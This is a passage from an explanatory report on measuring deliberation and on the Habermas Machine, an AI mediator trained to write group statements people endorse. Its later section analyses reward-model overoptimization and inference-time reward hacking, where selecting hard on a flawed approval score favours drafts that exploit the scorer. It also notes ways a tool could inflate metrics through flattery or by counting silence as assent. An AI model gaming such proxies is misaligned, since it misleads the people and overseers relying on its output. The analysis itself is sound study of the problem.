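| *Option:* leave it open | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The correlation between two rankings of n items without ties is 1 − 6D / (n × (n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Ana and Carla differ by two places on each of the four considerations, so D is 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 and the correlation is 1 − 96/60 = −0.6. On the three options, they differ by two places, one place and one place, so D is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. The same formula gives the correlations for the other pairs.

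| Pair | Considerations | Preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ana and Carla | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ben and Carla | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The gaps add up to 0.2, so the DRI is 1 − (2/3) × 0.2, or about 0.87. This score is high even though Ana and Ben disagree about everything. They contribute the smallest gap because their opposite choices follow from opposite priorities.

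Now suppose Ben and Carla ranked the considerations as Ana does but kept their own preferences. Every correlation on considerations would be 1, the gaps would be 2, 1.5 and 0.5, and the DRI would fall to about −1.67. The three would agree on what matters and still want different things for no visible reason. The formula can give scores below −1, although Flechtner describes the scale as running from −1 to 1. Real groups mostly score between 0 and 1.

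### What can raise the DRI?

The Bloomfield Track jury's index rose from −0.07 before its discussions to 0.49 afterwards. According to Niemeyer and colleagues, the jurors had agreed on many considerations from the start, but misleading claims from both sides of the public campaign had kept those considerations from shaping their choices. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums they studied, by an estimated 0.11 on average. In a Swedish study, it rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only filled in the surveys. These results are good evidence that organized discussion can raise the index, although all 19 forums were in Western countries and the analysis covers only 387 of the 722 people who took part.

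It is harder to show that a higher score always means better reasoning. The easiest way to get a perfect DRI is to recruit people who already think alike. Three copies of Ana would score 1 before anyone spoke, because their correlations would all be 1 and there would be no gaps. Two copies of Ana and two of Ben would also score 1, even if each pair had learned its reasons and its conclusion from a campaign leaflet and never listened to the other pair. A tool could therefore raise the score by teaching each camp to recite a matching set of reasons.

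A group's score can also rise because people leave. In one climate forum in the study, the more committed sceptics dropped out once they realized their views would not prevail, and the DRI of those who remained improved.

Niemeyer and colleagues argue that pressure to conform can't explain their results. They say it would normally lower the index, because people would go along with the group on the options without changing their minds about the reasons. They concede that conforming on both would raise the index. But in the forums they charted, pairs of people who still disagreed about both the options and the reasons also became more consistent, and answering in private removed much of the incentive to conform.

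Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2026), in *deliberr*, the manual for a software package that calculates the DRI, describe a statistical test that repeatedly breaks the links between considerations and preferences and counts how often the scrambled data score as high as the real data. In a group of identical people, giving each person someone else's preferences changes nothing, so a test of this kind should show that the perfect score is meaningless. It would not detect a problem with the two camps and their leaflets, because their reasons and choices really are linked. The package now uses an adjusted formula by default, so a reader comparing two studies needs to know which formula each one used.

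The DRI also depends on which statements the survey includes. If none of them mentions the bakery staff's jobs, the score can't reflect whether anyone took those jobs into account. Researchers traditionally draw the statements from long interviews and media coverage, which takes a lot of work and has no standard procedure. Flechtner's thesis proposes having a language model draft them from news articles, which would be quicker but would miss concerns that newspapers rarely cover. No choice of statements would show who dominated the conversation, or whether the group took Carla's story about her father seriously.

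### Knowledge, opinion change and agreement

Deliberative polls measure effects on individual participants. In this format, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, talks in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. The main measures are opinion change and knowledge gain, which is the increase in correct answers to factual questions. Tessler and colleagues note that such polls give participants an equal voice but are difficult to scale. Reber objects that the polls only survey what people think and don't let participants write proposals together.

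Knowledge gain is easy to interpret if the questions matter to the decision. But it can come from the briefing alone, and Niemeyer and colleagues warn that the effects of information and discussion are hard to separate. A comparison group that reads the briefing without talking helps separate them. An organizer could also inflate scores by highlighting the answers in the briefing. Knowledge gain also doesn't measure whether people use what they know. For example, Ben could memorize the daily traffic count without considering what it means for Ana's children.

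As Hohnen-Ford and colleagues pointed out, researchers can't tell from the amount of opinion change why people moved. People in like-minded groups, for example, can push one another towards more extreme views, and a slanted briefing is the easiest way to produce a large shift. Averages can also hide movement. If 20 residents out of 100 switch from open to closed and another 20 switch the other way, the totals stay the same although 40 people have changed their minds. To detect this, researchers have to follow individuals.

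Even a simple count of agreement depends on how agreement is defined. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, rescored 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Between 24% and 57% of the groups reached full consensus, depending on how the scoring treated participation and people's final answers. About a fifth of the participants never posted anything. Counting silence as assent is the easiest way to raise a consensus rate, and a tool could have much the same effect by making it tedious to object.

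### Understanding an opponent

Most studies measure understanding by asking people how much they understand. Li and colleagues, for instance, had participants rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood the other side's reasons. Self-reports are quick, and they record whether someone feels more open to an opponent. But people tend to overestimate how well they understand things, and often notice this only when they have to explain them.

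People's ratings of their own understanding can therefore fall as their understanding improves. In Li and colleagues' study, participants who wrote answers to reflection questions without a chatbot rated their understanding of the policy 0.20 standard deviations lower than those who watched an unrelated video. The researchers think the people who wrote answers had discovered how little they knew. The easiest way to raise such a rating is to flatter people, or to give them a summary that makes a hard question look easy.

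Testing whether people can give the other side's reasons is stricter than asking them to rate their own understanding. For example, Ana writes Ben's case for keeping the street open, and Ben decides whether it states his view fairly. In a variant sometimes called the ideological Turing test, judges read Ana's version alongside statements by people who hold the view and try to pick out hers.

The test also has weaknesses. Ben might reject a fair summary out of annoyance or accept a poor one to be kind, so several opponents should judge each summary. Ana could also pass by repeating Ben's sentences or letting a chatbot write the summary. Asking her a follow-up question, such as what Ben would say about evening deliveries, makes both harder. Even if she passes honestly, the test doesn't measure whether she gives his reasons any weight. A skilled campaigner, for example, may know the other side's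 case very well and use that knowledge only to defeat it.

### Measuring hostility

The usual measure of affective polarization is the feeling thermometer. People rate a group, such as the supporters of a political party, from 0 degrees for very cold to 100 for very warm, with 50 as neutral. Researchers either use a person's rating of the opposing side on its own or subtract it from the person's rating of their own side. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60.

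The two methods can give different answers. If that person later rates their own party 65 and still rates the other party 20, the gap has shrunk to 45, although they feel no warmer towards their opponents. Measuring the gap counts disillusionment with one's own party as progress, so a study should report both ratings and not only the difference.

The wording matters too, because people may picture a party's leaders when the researcher is interested in its ordinary voters. Warmth also isn't the same as respect. The thermometer would record only Ana's intense dislike of Ben, even if she defended his right to speak at the council meeting, which is roughly how Mouffe wants adversaries to behave.

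A tool could easily raise the warmth rating by steering the two of them from the street to a pleasant chat about their dogs, then asking for the rating right afterwards. A second rating some weeks later would show whether the warmth lasted, and one taken after a real argument would be a harder test.

### Do the measures rise and fall together?

If the measures usually rose together, they would be safer targets, because a tool that raised one would tend to raise the others. Only some parts of the DQI rise together. In the Commons debate, speeches with fuller justifications also showed more respect for groups and appealed more often to the common good, with correlations of about 0.8, but respect for other people's demands fell as the other scores rose. That negative result rests on only nine speeches, and Steenbergen and colleagues suspect that Britain's adversarial politics may explain it.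 Even so, combining the scores into a single total can hide a trade-off between them.

The quality of a discussion's process also doesn't always predict its outcome. Flechtner cites two studies of human deliberation as evidence that respectful, well-run discussions can fail to improve a group's reasoning. Groups made up entirely of language models are an extreme case, with discourse scores close to those of humans but much smaller DRI gains. How much people change their opinions seems largely independent of discourse quality. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the reflection chatbot raised DQI scores, but participants' views changed about as much overall as without it.

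The two indices may also favour different people. Niemeyer and colleagues describe a study of Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll, in which the least educated participants were the least skilled deliberators. In their own data, education made little difference to the DRI. If this pattern holds more widely, a tool optimized for the DQI would favour an educated way of speaking, as Young feared, and a tool optimized for the DRI would be less likely to do so.

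Scoring the same human forums on both indices would directly test whether groups that talk better also reason more consistently. Niemeyer and colleagues propose such a study as future work. Flechtner recommends reporting discourse quality, the DRI and the diversity of a group's opening views together, because a gain in consistency means more in a group that began with real differences. By that standard, the 0.87 for Ana, Ben and Carla means more than the perfect score for three copies of Ana.

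## How does a tool built to find agreement work, and what did it achieve?

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's AI mediator, and experiments testing it with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers trained it to write group statements that maximize endorsement, meaning how strongly the group's members agree with a statement.

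They call the machine a "caucus mediator". In caucus mediation, a mediator meets each party in private and then proposes terms that all of them might accept, like a labour mediator who walks between two rooms. People may speak more frankly when no opponent is listening, and nobody can win by talking the longest. But they can't question one another.

### From private opinions to a group statement

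Most groups had five members, who spent about 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each member takes five minutes to write a private opinion on a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" The opinions averaged 65 words and usually included a reason.
2. A language model receives the question and all the opinions, and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates, given what that member wrote.
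4. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners, which it shows to the group.
5. The members rate and rank these statements themselves, and the same election rule picks the group's winner.
6. Each member writes a private critique of the winner. The language model drafts new candidates from the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques, and the group ranks a new set of statements.
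7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

In the street dispute, the first winning statement might be to close the street on Sundays. Ben would write in his critique that Sunday is the bakery's busiest day, and the revised statement might move the closure to Monday. Ana would see the new day but wouldn't necessarily learn who had asked for it or why.

The predictions in step 3 come from a reward model that the researchers trained on earlier participants' rankings. They broke each ranking into pairs, such as "this person put statement X above statement Y". The model gives each statement a score r for a person with a given opinion, and the scores translate into a probability:

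P(the person prefers X to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(X) − r(Y))))

When two statements have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring statement's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The model learns what people with a certain opinion tend to rank highly, which may differ from what they would accept after hearing a good argument.

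### How the simulated election works

The machine combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting. For every pair of statements, it counts how many members are predicted to rank each above the other. A statement that beats all the others head to head wins.

Sometimes no statement beats every other one. Suppose nine people rank three statements. Four rank them X, Y, Z, three rank them Z, X, Y, and two rank them Y, Z, X. Then X beats Y by 7 to 2, Y beats Z by 6 to 3, and Z beats X by 5 to 4. The Schulze method resolves this cycle by comparing chains of victories. A chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its weakest victory. The chain from X through Y to Z has a strength of 6, while Z's direct victory over X has a strength of only 5, so X finishes above Z. X's direct victory over Y has a strength of 7, while the chain from Y through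 Z to X has a strength of 5, so X also finishes above Y and wins the election.

Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method, which has a property called independence of clones that keeps very similar statements from splitting the vote. This matters when one model writes all 16 candidates, because some are likely to be near copies. Suppose four of seven people want a street closed on Sundays and three want it open. If the closure plan appears in two wordings and only first choices count, its four supporters may split two and two, and the open street wins with three votes. Under the Schulze method, both wordings still beat the open street by 4 to 3.

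### When the counting rule decides the result

The machine's 2022 predecessor used predicted scores instead of rankings. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* gives a single formula for the welfare functions that combined them:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Each u is one member's predicted agreement with a statement, n is the number of members, and α sets how heavily the function penalizes inequality. When α is 0, W is the average score, which is the utilitarian rule. As α rises, low scores count for more, and in the limit W follows the Rawlsian rule. The formula is undefined at α = 1, so the n-th root of the product of the scores is used instead.

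The choice between rankings and scores can decide which statement wins. Suppose three members of a group of five score statement A at 7 and statement B at 5, and the other two score A at 1 and B at 5. A wins if the group uses rankings, because three of the five prefer it, but B wins if the group averages the scores, by 5 to 4.6.

| | Statement A | Statement B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who rank it first | 3 | 2 | A |
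| Average score (α = 0) | 4.6 | 5 | B |
| Root of the product (α = 1) | 3.2 | 5 | B |
| Lowest score (Rawlsian) | 1 | 5 | B |

Ranked voting picks A, but every welfare function in the family picks B, even the average, which is the most favourable to A.

There are good reasons to use rankings anyway. Adding up scores assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, which Tessler and colleagues called questionable in 2026. They also noted that scores may reward exaggeration. If the three supporters of A lowered their score for B from 5 to 4, B's average would fall to 4.4 and A would win, although nobody's order of preference had changed. Rankings aren't affected by that kind of exaggeration, but they also don't show that two members can't stand A. B looks like the better answer for a tool meant to find common ground. The Schulze method can't select B here, so the group has to rely on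 the drafts and critiques.

It's unclear how often this happens in practice. The predecessor's designers ran an experiment in which the system picked statements by the utilitarian rule, the Rawlsian rule and the rule at α = 1. They found no reliable difference in the average or lowest agreement. In the only statistically significant comparison, the utilitarian choices did better than the Rawlsian ones for the least satisfied member, whom the Rawlsian rule is meant to favor. The designers suspect that statements with a high average also tended to please the strongest dissenter, so the system was usually choosing among similar drafts under any of the rules. The experiment didn't include ranked voting, and a group with a firm majority might produce more statements like A.

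The predecessor found agreement fairly often. On questions that divided a group, at least one of its statements won at least mild agreement from every member in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% when the system returned drafts without scoring them. The researchers also secretly left some members' opinions out of the drafting. Those members agreed with the statements about half a point less on a seven-point scale but rated the statements' quality about the same. This is good evidence that the statements reflected the particular group and weren't just pleasant things anyone would agree with.

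### Did people prefer its statements to a human mediator's?

To compare the Habermas Machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus each time the group liked their statement best. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. This experiment had no revision stage, so they saw no critiques. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated their quality higher.

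The machine had a real but modest advantage over amateur mediators. Professional mediators might have done better, and much of their skill lies in going back to the parties, which this experiment didn't allow. The machine also wrote longer statements, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105. Length affected people's judgments, but the machine still led in endorsement after the researchers controlled for it. Speed is a clearer advantage, because the machine took seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

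Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, also judged the statements. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative, less likely to express the writer's own opinion and better at capturing the majority's view. But the researchers detected no difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, which is a stronger claim than those two results support.

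In three larger sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, members preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the first one in 64% to 68% of choices. To test whether people simply liked whatever came last, after they had put in more work, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank new statements, some from a version of the machine that received the critiques and some from a version that didn't. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, so the content of the critiques mattered and not just the effort of writing them.

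### Did opinions converge?

Members rated their position on each question before and after the whole session. Tessler and colleagues measured convergence with a "group agreement" score, the difference between the percentages of members on the two sides. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 percentage points, a four-to-one split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

The score rose by about eight points on average in the three larger sets of groups. The rise would be the same if one group in five went from a three-to-two split to a four-to-one split and the others stayed the same. In the first set, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

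To test whether the machine's statements were responsible for the rise in agreement, the researchers had 372 people read and rate each other's opinions instead. Agreement didn't change in these groups. The paper calls this exercise unmediated exchange, but it wasn't a discussion, because people couldn't reply to one another. They also didn't write critiques, as the other groups had. The experiment therefore shows that reading and rating other people's opinions has less effect than the full procedure, but not how the machine compares with five people talking for an hour.

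The machine may not be essential to the effect either. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged to a similar degree in rounds where a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. Tessler and colleagues suggest that caucus mediation itself may bring people together.

People's reports about their own views are harder to interpret. They reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30.1% of rounds and not changing in 60.3%. Yet in 66.6% of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. Some of them had probably found a better wording for what they already thought, so people can endorse a well-written statement without changing their position.

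### How much weight did minorities get?

A mediator could raise average endorsement by writing for the majority and ignoring everyone else. To test for this, Tessler and colleagues used a program that turns text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. For each question, they drew a line from a sentence that rejects a proposal to one that supports it, and measured where each opinion and group statement fell along that line. They then calculated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would produce each group statement's position.

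The critiques helped minorities slightly. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their views had the same weight, 0.29, in the first statements. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36. If the majority were at 0.8 and the minority at 0.2 on a scale from 0 (full rejection) to 1 (full support), this increase would move the statement from about 0.63 to about 0.58.

The measure is also rough. Positions on the line correlated at 0.64 with people's ratings of their own positions, so the measure missed much of the difference between people's views. A statement can also land near the middle either because it gives both sides' arguments or because it says very little. The weight of 0.36 is evidence against the claim that the machine just caters to the majority, but it doesn't show whether the statement includes Ben's actual objection.

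Opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The side that started larger grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the smaller side grew in 20% to 26%. The researchers tested whether members shifted because they had seen more statements that leaned towards the majority, and found no such link.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, which tends to attract a particular kind of person. For a stronger test, Tessler and colleagues had the Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for citizens' assemblies, find 200 people who together matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups, using the same procedure. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one had no expert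 testimony or fact-finding.

Endorsement was about as high as in the earlier experiments, and agreement within groups rose again. Because every group had the same questions, the researchers could also look for shifts across the whole assembly. They found some evidence of them on five questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
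| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was weaker for the last three. Views on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, which could easily be due to chance.

Separate groups that never met had moved in the same direction, which could be due to good arguments or to a slant in the language model that wrote statements for all of them. Tessler and colleagues tested for a slant by checking whether groups moved further towards a position when more of the statements written for them leaned that way. The estimated link was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the test found no evidence of steering but did not rule it out. A second assembly without the AI mediator would have helped show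 whether the mediator caused the shift, since a few weeks of thinking about prisons might change people's minds even without one.

### Replications and later versions

The central findings held in all three larger sets of groups and in the assembly, and the researchers registered their sample sizes and main analyses in advance. But the machine's designers ran all of these tests, with British participants and questions on British politics. A test by an independent team in another country would be a more demanding check.

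The Habermas Machine runs on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Its designers found that it did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given instructions but no special training for the task. Both models are now several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a current model would need that training.

In 2026, Tessler and colleagues proposed a way to serve much larger groups. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then combine the tables in clusters of ten, then combine the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at each level, which is easier than checking one summary of a thousand opinions. But a view held by one person at every table, or 100 people in total, could disappear at the first stage. This version has not yet been tested.

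*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different limit of tools like the Habermas Machine, which save the mediator's time but still require participants to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Its solution is to let AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would remove the only part of the procedure where people still respond to each other's views, even indirectly, and the machine's critics already consider that part too small.

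### Does the machine misread Habermas?

The designers explain the name by saying that Habermas expected agreement to emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández calls this a misunderstanding, because Habermas doesn't require a discussion to end in agreement. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) make the same point in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* compares the machine with Habermas's theory and raises doubts about the nature of the agreement it generates, its moral inclusivity and the idea of rationality behind it.

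The critics are right about Habermas, but a misnamed tool can still be useful. Palomo Hernández's more serious complaint is that the machine treats agreement as necessary. In his view, it can't end by finding two sides irreconcilable, and it treats its final statement as closed to further debate.

Tessler and colleagues define the machine's goal more loosely in their 2026 paper. They use "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" counts as common ground, because it gives people an agenda for a vote or a negotiation. They also describe the machine's statements as proposals that people can change or reject.

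This answers the complaint about closure, since whoever runs the process decides whether the final statement ends the debate, but it only partly answers the complaint about agreement. The machine could write, "We agree that the children must be safe, but we disagree on whether the bakery could survive a closure," but that draft would have to win an election against others that leave the disagreement out. The reward model learned from what people rank highly, so the machine will describe a disagreement only when it predicts that members will like the description. In the 2024 experiments, its statements typically took the form "We believe…" and set out shared views.

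A designer who wants honest disagreement to count as success therefore has to put it in the objective. Zaghouani proposes requiring every candidate statement to include a line naming an unresolved conflict of values within the group, and at least one criticism from a minority. Groups that really agree would need an exemption, or the system would invent conflicts for them.

### Can people deliberate without addressing one another?

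Oleart and Palomo Hernández call the procedure "deliberation without citizens". People write twice and evaluate twice, always alone. They never have to defend an opinion to someone who rejects it, and no one can ask them what they mean. According to Palomo Hernández, the machine takes people's preferences as given and looks for the text that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation should help people work out what their preferences ought to be. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experiments' statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation.

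Flechtner questions what the experiments are evidence for. They show that the machine is good at writing statements that people rank highly, but not whether the members reasoned their way to common ground or the machine found a wording that everyone could accept. Flechtner says that the published result fits both explanations, not that it is wrong.

Tessler and colleagues concede that caucus mediation does little to build trust, empathy or a sense of give and take, but they say its privacy also removes the pressure to say what others want to hear. In their surveys, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They add that political decisions affect many people who would never get a seat in a face-to-face meeting, and that a digital process could include more of them. They say it is an open empirical question whether a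 group has to build trust before it can produce a good proposal and stick to it.

The critics have the stronger case if the machine is meant to replace discussion. Members do learn each other's reasons, because most opinions include one and the group statement can repeat it. But they read each reason in the machine's words and can't test it with a follow-up question. If Ben claims that he can't take deliveries before nine, Ana can question this only once, in her critique, and only if the group statement includes the claim. The machine doesn't check facts either, so a false claim that nobody challenges can end up in the final text.

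The objection is much weaker if a group uses the machine for part of the process. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human mediator could have it write a first draft, then edit the draft before sharing it. The four neighbours could then argue over that draft in person. Researchers could also settle Flechtner's question by measuring the Deliberative Reason Index before and after a session. If members had only found an acceptable wording, their reasons and choices should fit together no better than before.

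### Does apparent neutrality discourage scrutiny?

Palomo Hernández argues that the machine is not neutral, although people may trust its statements more than a neighbour's because it has no personal stake in the issue. Its designers judge mediation by its efficiency, fairness and scalability, and each of these reflects a view of what deliberation should be. They also influenced the agenda by writing the examples from which a language model generated the questions, and by removing any questions that seemed likely to provoke extremist or offensive comments. He thinks Google has a commercial interest in the result too, because a tool that appears to heal divisions makes AI look less in need of regulation.

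The complaint about the agenda applies to the experiments more than to the tool, since a group could bring its own question, as Palomo Hernández himself notes. The point about hidden values is harder to dismiss, as statements A and B illustrate. Choosing between a ranked vote and an average means choosing how much a strong objection from two people should matter, and members who see only the winning statement don't know that anyone made that choice. The idea that a neutral appearance makes people less careful has less support. The outside judges thought the machine's statements sounded less like one person's opinion, but the experiments didn't measure whether members checked them less closely. Some people may instead distrust a statement because an algorithm wrote it.

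Tessler and colleagues accept that the system needs checking. They argue that a separate counting rule at least gives people something definite to inspect and change, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't. They would also like members to see the rankings of the candidates that the reward model predicts for them, and to correct any errors. This matters most for people whose opinions the model may misread, such as those who write in non-standard English, because a fair count can't help them if their predicted rankings are wrong.

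These are good proposals, but the experiments didn't include them. Until a tool includes them, its users have to trust that its predictions are fair. An organizer could start more simply by showing the group both A and B, along with the rule that favours each. The two members who scored A at 1 would then know that another statement was available, and the group could discuss whether three votes to two was enough.

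## What goes wrong when agreement is pursued hard?

When the Habermas Machine's designers tested its parts separately, the simulated election that chooses among its drafts did the most to produce statements that people endorsed. Tessler and colleagues mention 32 as a possible number of drafts, twice as many as in the 2024 experiments. A larger pool should contain a better statement, but it also contains more statements that the reward model overrates.

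### The best of 32 drafts

Suppose a draft's predicted approval is its real merit plus an unrelated error, and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Predicted approval then has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 32 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring draft of 32 has a predicted approval of about 2.07 × 1.41 = 2.9.

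Only part of that score is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that shows how much:

expected merit = score × variance of merit / (variance of merit + variance of error)

The two variances are equal here, so the winner's merit is half its score, or about 1.5.

| Variance of error | Winner's score | Winner's real merit |
|---|---|---|
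| 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

As prediction errors grow, the winning statement's predicted approval rises while its actual approval falls. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. An organizer who compared two mediators by the predicted approval of their winning statements could easily pick the less accurate mediator.

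Choosing by score still helps. When the two variances are equal, the highest-scoring of 16 drafts has an average merit of about 1.2, compared with 0 for a draft picked at random. Under these assumptions, a larger pool always gives a better statement on average, though merit improves by less than the scores do.

### Rare, large errors

Real errors may not follow a bell curve. Suppose the reward model predicts merit perfectly, except that it adds ten points to any draft containing a certain pleasing phrase. One draft in 50 has the phrase, and such a draft almost always beats one without it. In a pool of 16, there is a 28% chance that at least one draft has the phrase, and the winner's average merit is about 1.3. In a pool of 64, the chance rises to 73% and the winner's average merit falls to about 0.9. The larger pool contains better drafts, but the system more often fails to choose them.

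A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than a bell curve would allow. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from optimizing a measure depends on how heavy-tailed its errors are. If the errors are normally distributed, the measure's link to the goal weakens only very slowly as selection gets harder. But if merit has an upper limit and the errors are heavy-tailed enough, harder selection first raises merit and then lowers it, until the winner is no better than a random pick. By their rough rule for such errors, even a measure with a 0.99 correlation to the goal can do harm when used to select fewer than the top 14% of candidates. Picking one draft out of 32 would require a correlation of about 0.9995.

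Gao and colleagues observed a similar rise and fall in language models in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected the best of up to 60,000 answers by a small model's scores and checked what the large model thought of the winner. Its score followed this curve:

R = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The number of answers is n, and d measures how far selection moves the output from a typical answer. The early gains depend on α and the later damage on β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, R would be 0.96 for the best of 32 answers, peak at 1.0 for the best of about 150, and fall to 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage.

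Those were GPT-3-generation models, and later research has found that the decline isn't universal. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and immediate decline. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), selection can keep improving results even with heavy-tailed scores, as long as correct answers dominate the highest scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reviews evidence that combining several reward models reduces the problem without eliminating it, and proposes a more pessimistic selection method.

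Designers can test which pattern a mediator follows by asking people to rate some of its lower-ranked drafts along with the winners. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes a check of this kind, which compares true quality with score rank in an audit sample to decide when to stop selecting harder. The members' vote in the Habermas Machine is also a partial safeguard, because a draft that the reward model scores highly but members dislike will probably lose. But the vote can't help if people approve of a statement that is no use to them.

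### Does seeking agreement breed vagueness?

All four neighbours could sign "our street should be safe and convenient for everyone" because each could read their own plan into it. If vague wording reliably won wider support, training a mediator for agreement would teach it to be vague. Vagueness can be useful, as when a law must cover unforeseen technologies, but it can leave people unsure what they have agreed to.

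Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether ambiguity does win support. Their measure, called DELTA, counts a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about what it means in concrete cases. Each rater answers two questions about each case: does the statement permit this, and does it prohibit this? A rater who answers only "permits" counts as 1, one who answers only "prohibits" counts as 0, and one who answers neither or both counts as 0.5. If x̄ is the raters' average for a case, then

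DELTA = the average, over all cases, of 4 × x̄ × (1 − x̄)

A case scores 0 if the raters all give the same definite answer and 1 if they are evenly split. The neighbours might judge their vague statement like this:

| Case | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | x̄ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A van unloads at the bakery at noon on Sunday | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Carla drives her father home at noon on Sunday | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

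The statement's DELTA is the average of 1 and 0.75, or about 0.88. The plan to close the street on Sundays with an exception for Carla would score 0, because all four can see that it prohibits the van and permits Carla's car, even if Ben hates the plan.

The formula also treats a statement as ambiguous on cases it doesn't address. If the researchers added a case about a new speed bump, all four neighbours would answer "neither" for the Sunday plan. That case would score 1 and raise the plan's DELTA to 0.33, although the plan is as clear as before. Scores are therefore comparable only between statements judged on the same cases by the same raters.

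Dong and colleagues used language models to invent the cases and play 30 raters with opposing interests. They applied their measure of ambiguity to four public consultations on Polis, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. They defined a statement's cross-group support as the level of support in whichever of the two opinion groups liked it less. If ambiguity helped people agree, ambiguous statements should have had more cross-group support. None of the four consultations showed a stable link in that direction, and in the one on energy, ambiguous statements had slightly less cross-group support.

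They also scored 612 winning statements from the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly, and looked at 1,706 ratings from groups whose members had started on opposite sides. Fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, and more slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed barely changed, so ambiguity seems to have weakened support without winning over opponents.

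This is limited evidence against the simple charge that agreement comes from vagueness. The data are correlational, and the analysis didn't control for statement length. The raters were simulated people, including a Michigan homeowner who judged statements about British prisons. On a separate set of 20 university speech policies, the simulated scores correlated at only 0.48 with human raters' scores. The Polis statements were also machine-translated.

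If a tool counts signatures, "slightly agree" counts as much as "strongly agree", so a clearer statement gains no advantage by winning stronger agreement. Rewarding strong agreement would give it one. Tessler and colleagues worry about bland statements in very large groups, while these statements came from groups of four or five. Designers can also ask for clarity directly. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) prompts a language model to take "a single, clear stance" and include a very high level of detail.

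### What happened when facilitators pushed for agreement?

A facilitator can influence the conversation as well as the final text. In two studies by Parisi and colleagues, 879 people helped divide a real $7,200 among charities. Each group of three had three five-minute chats, and each chat covered a different three of the nine charities. Members privately chose a split before and after each chat.

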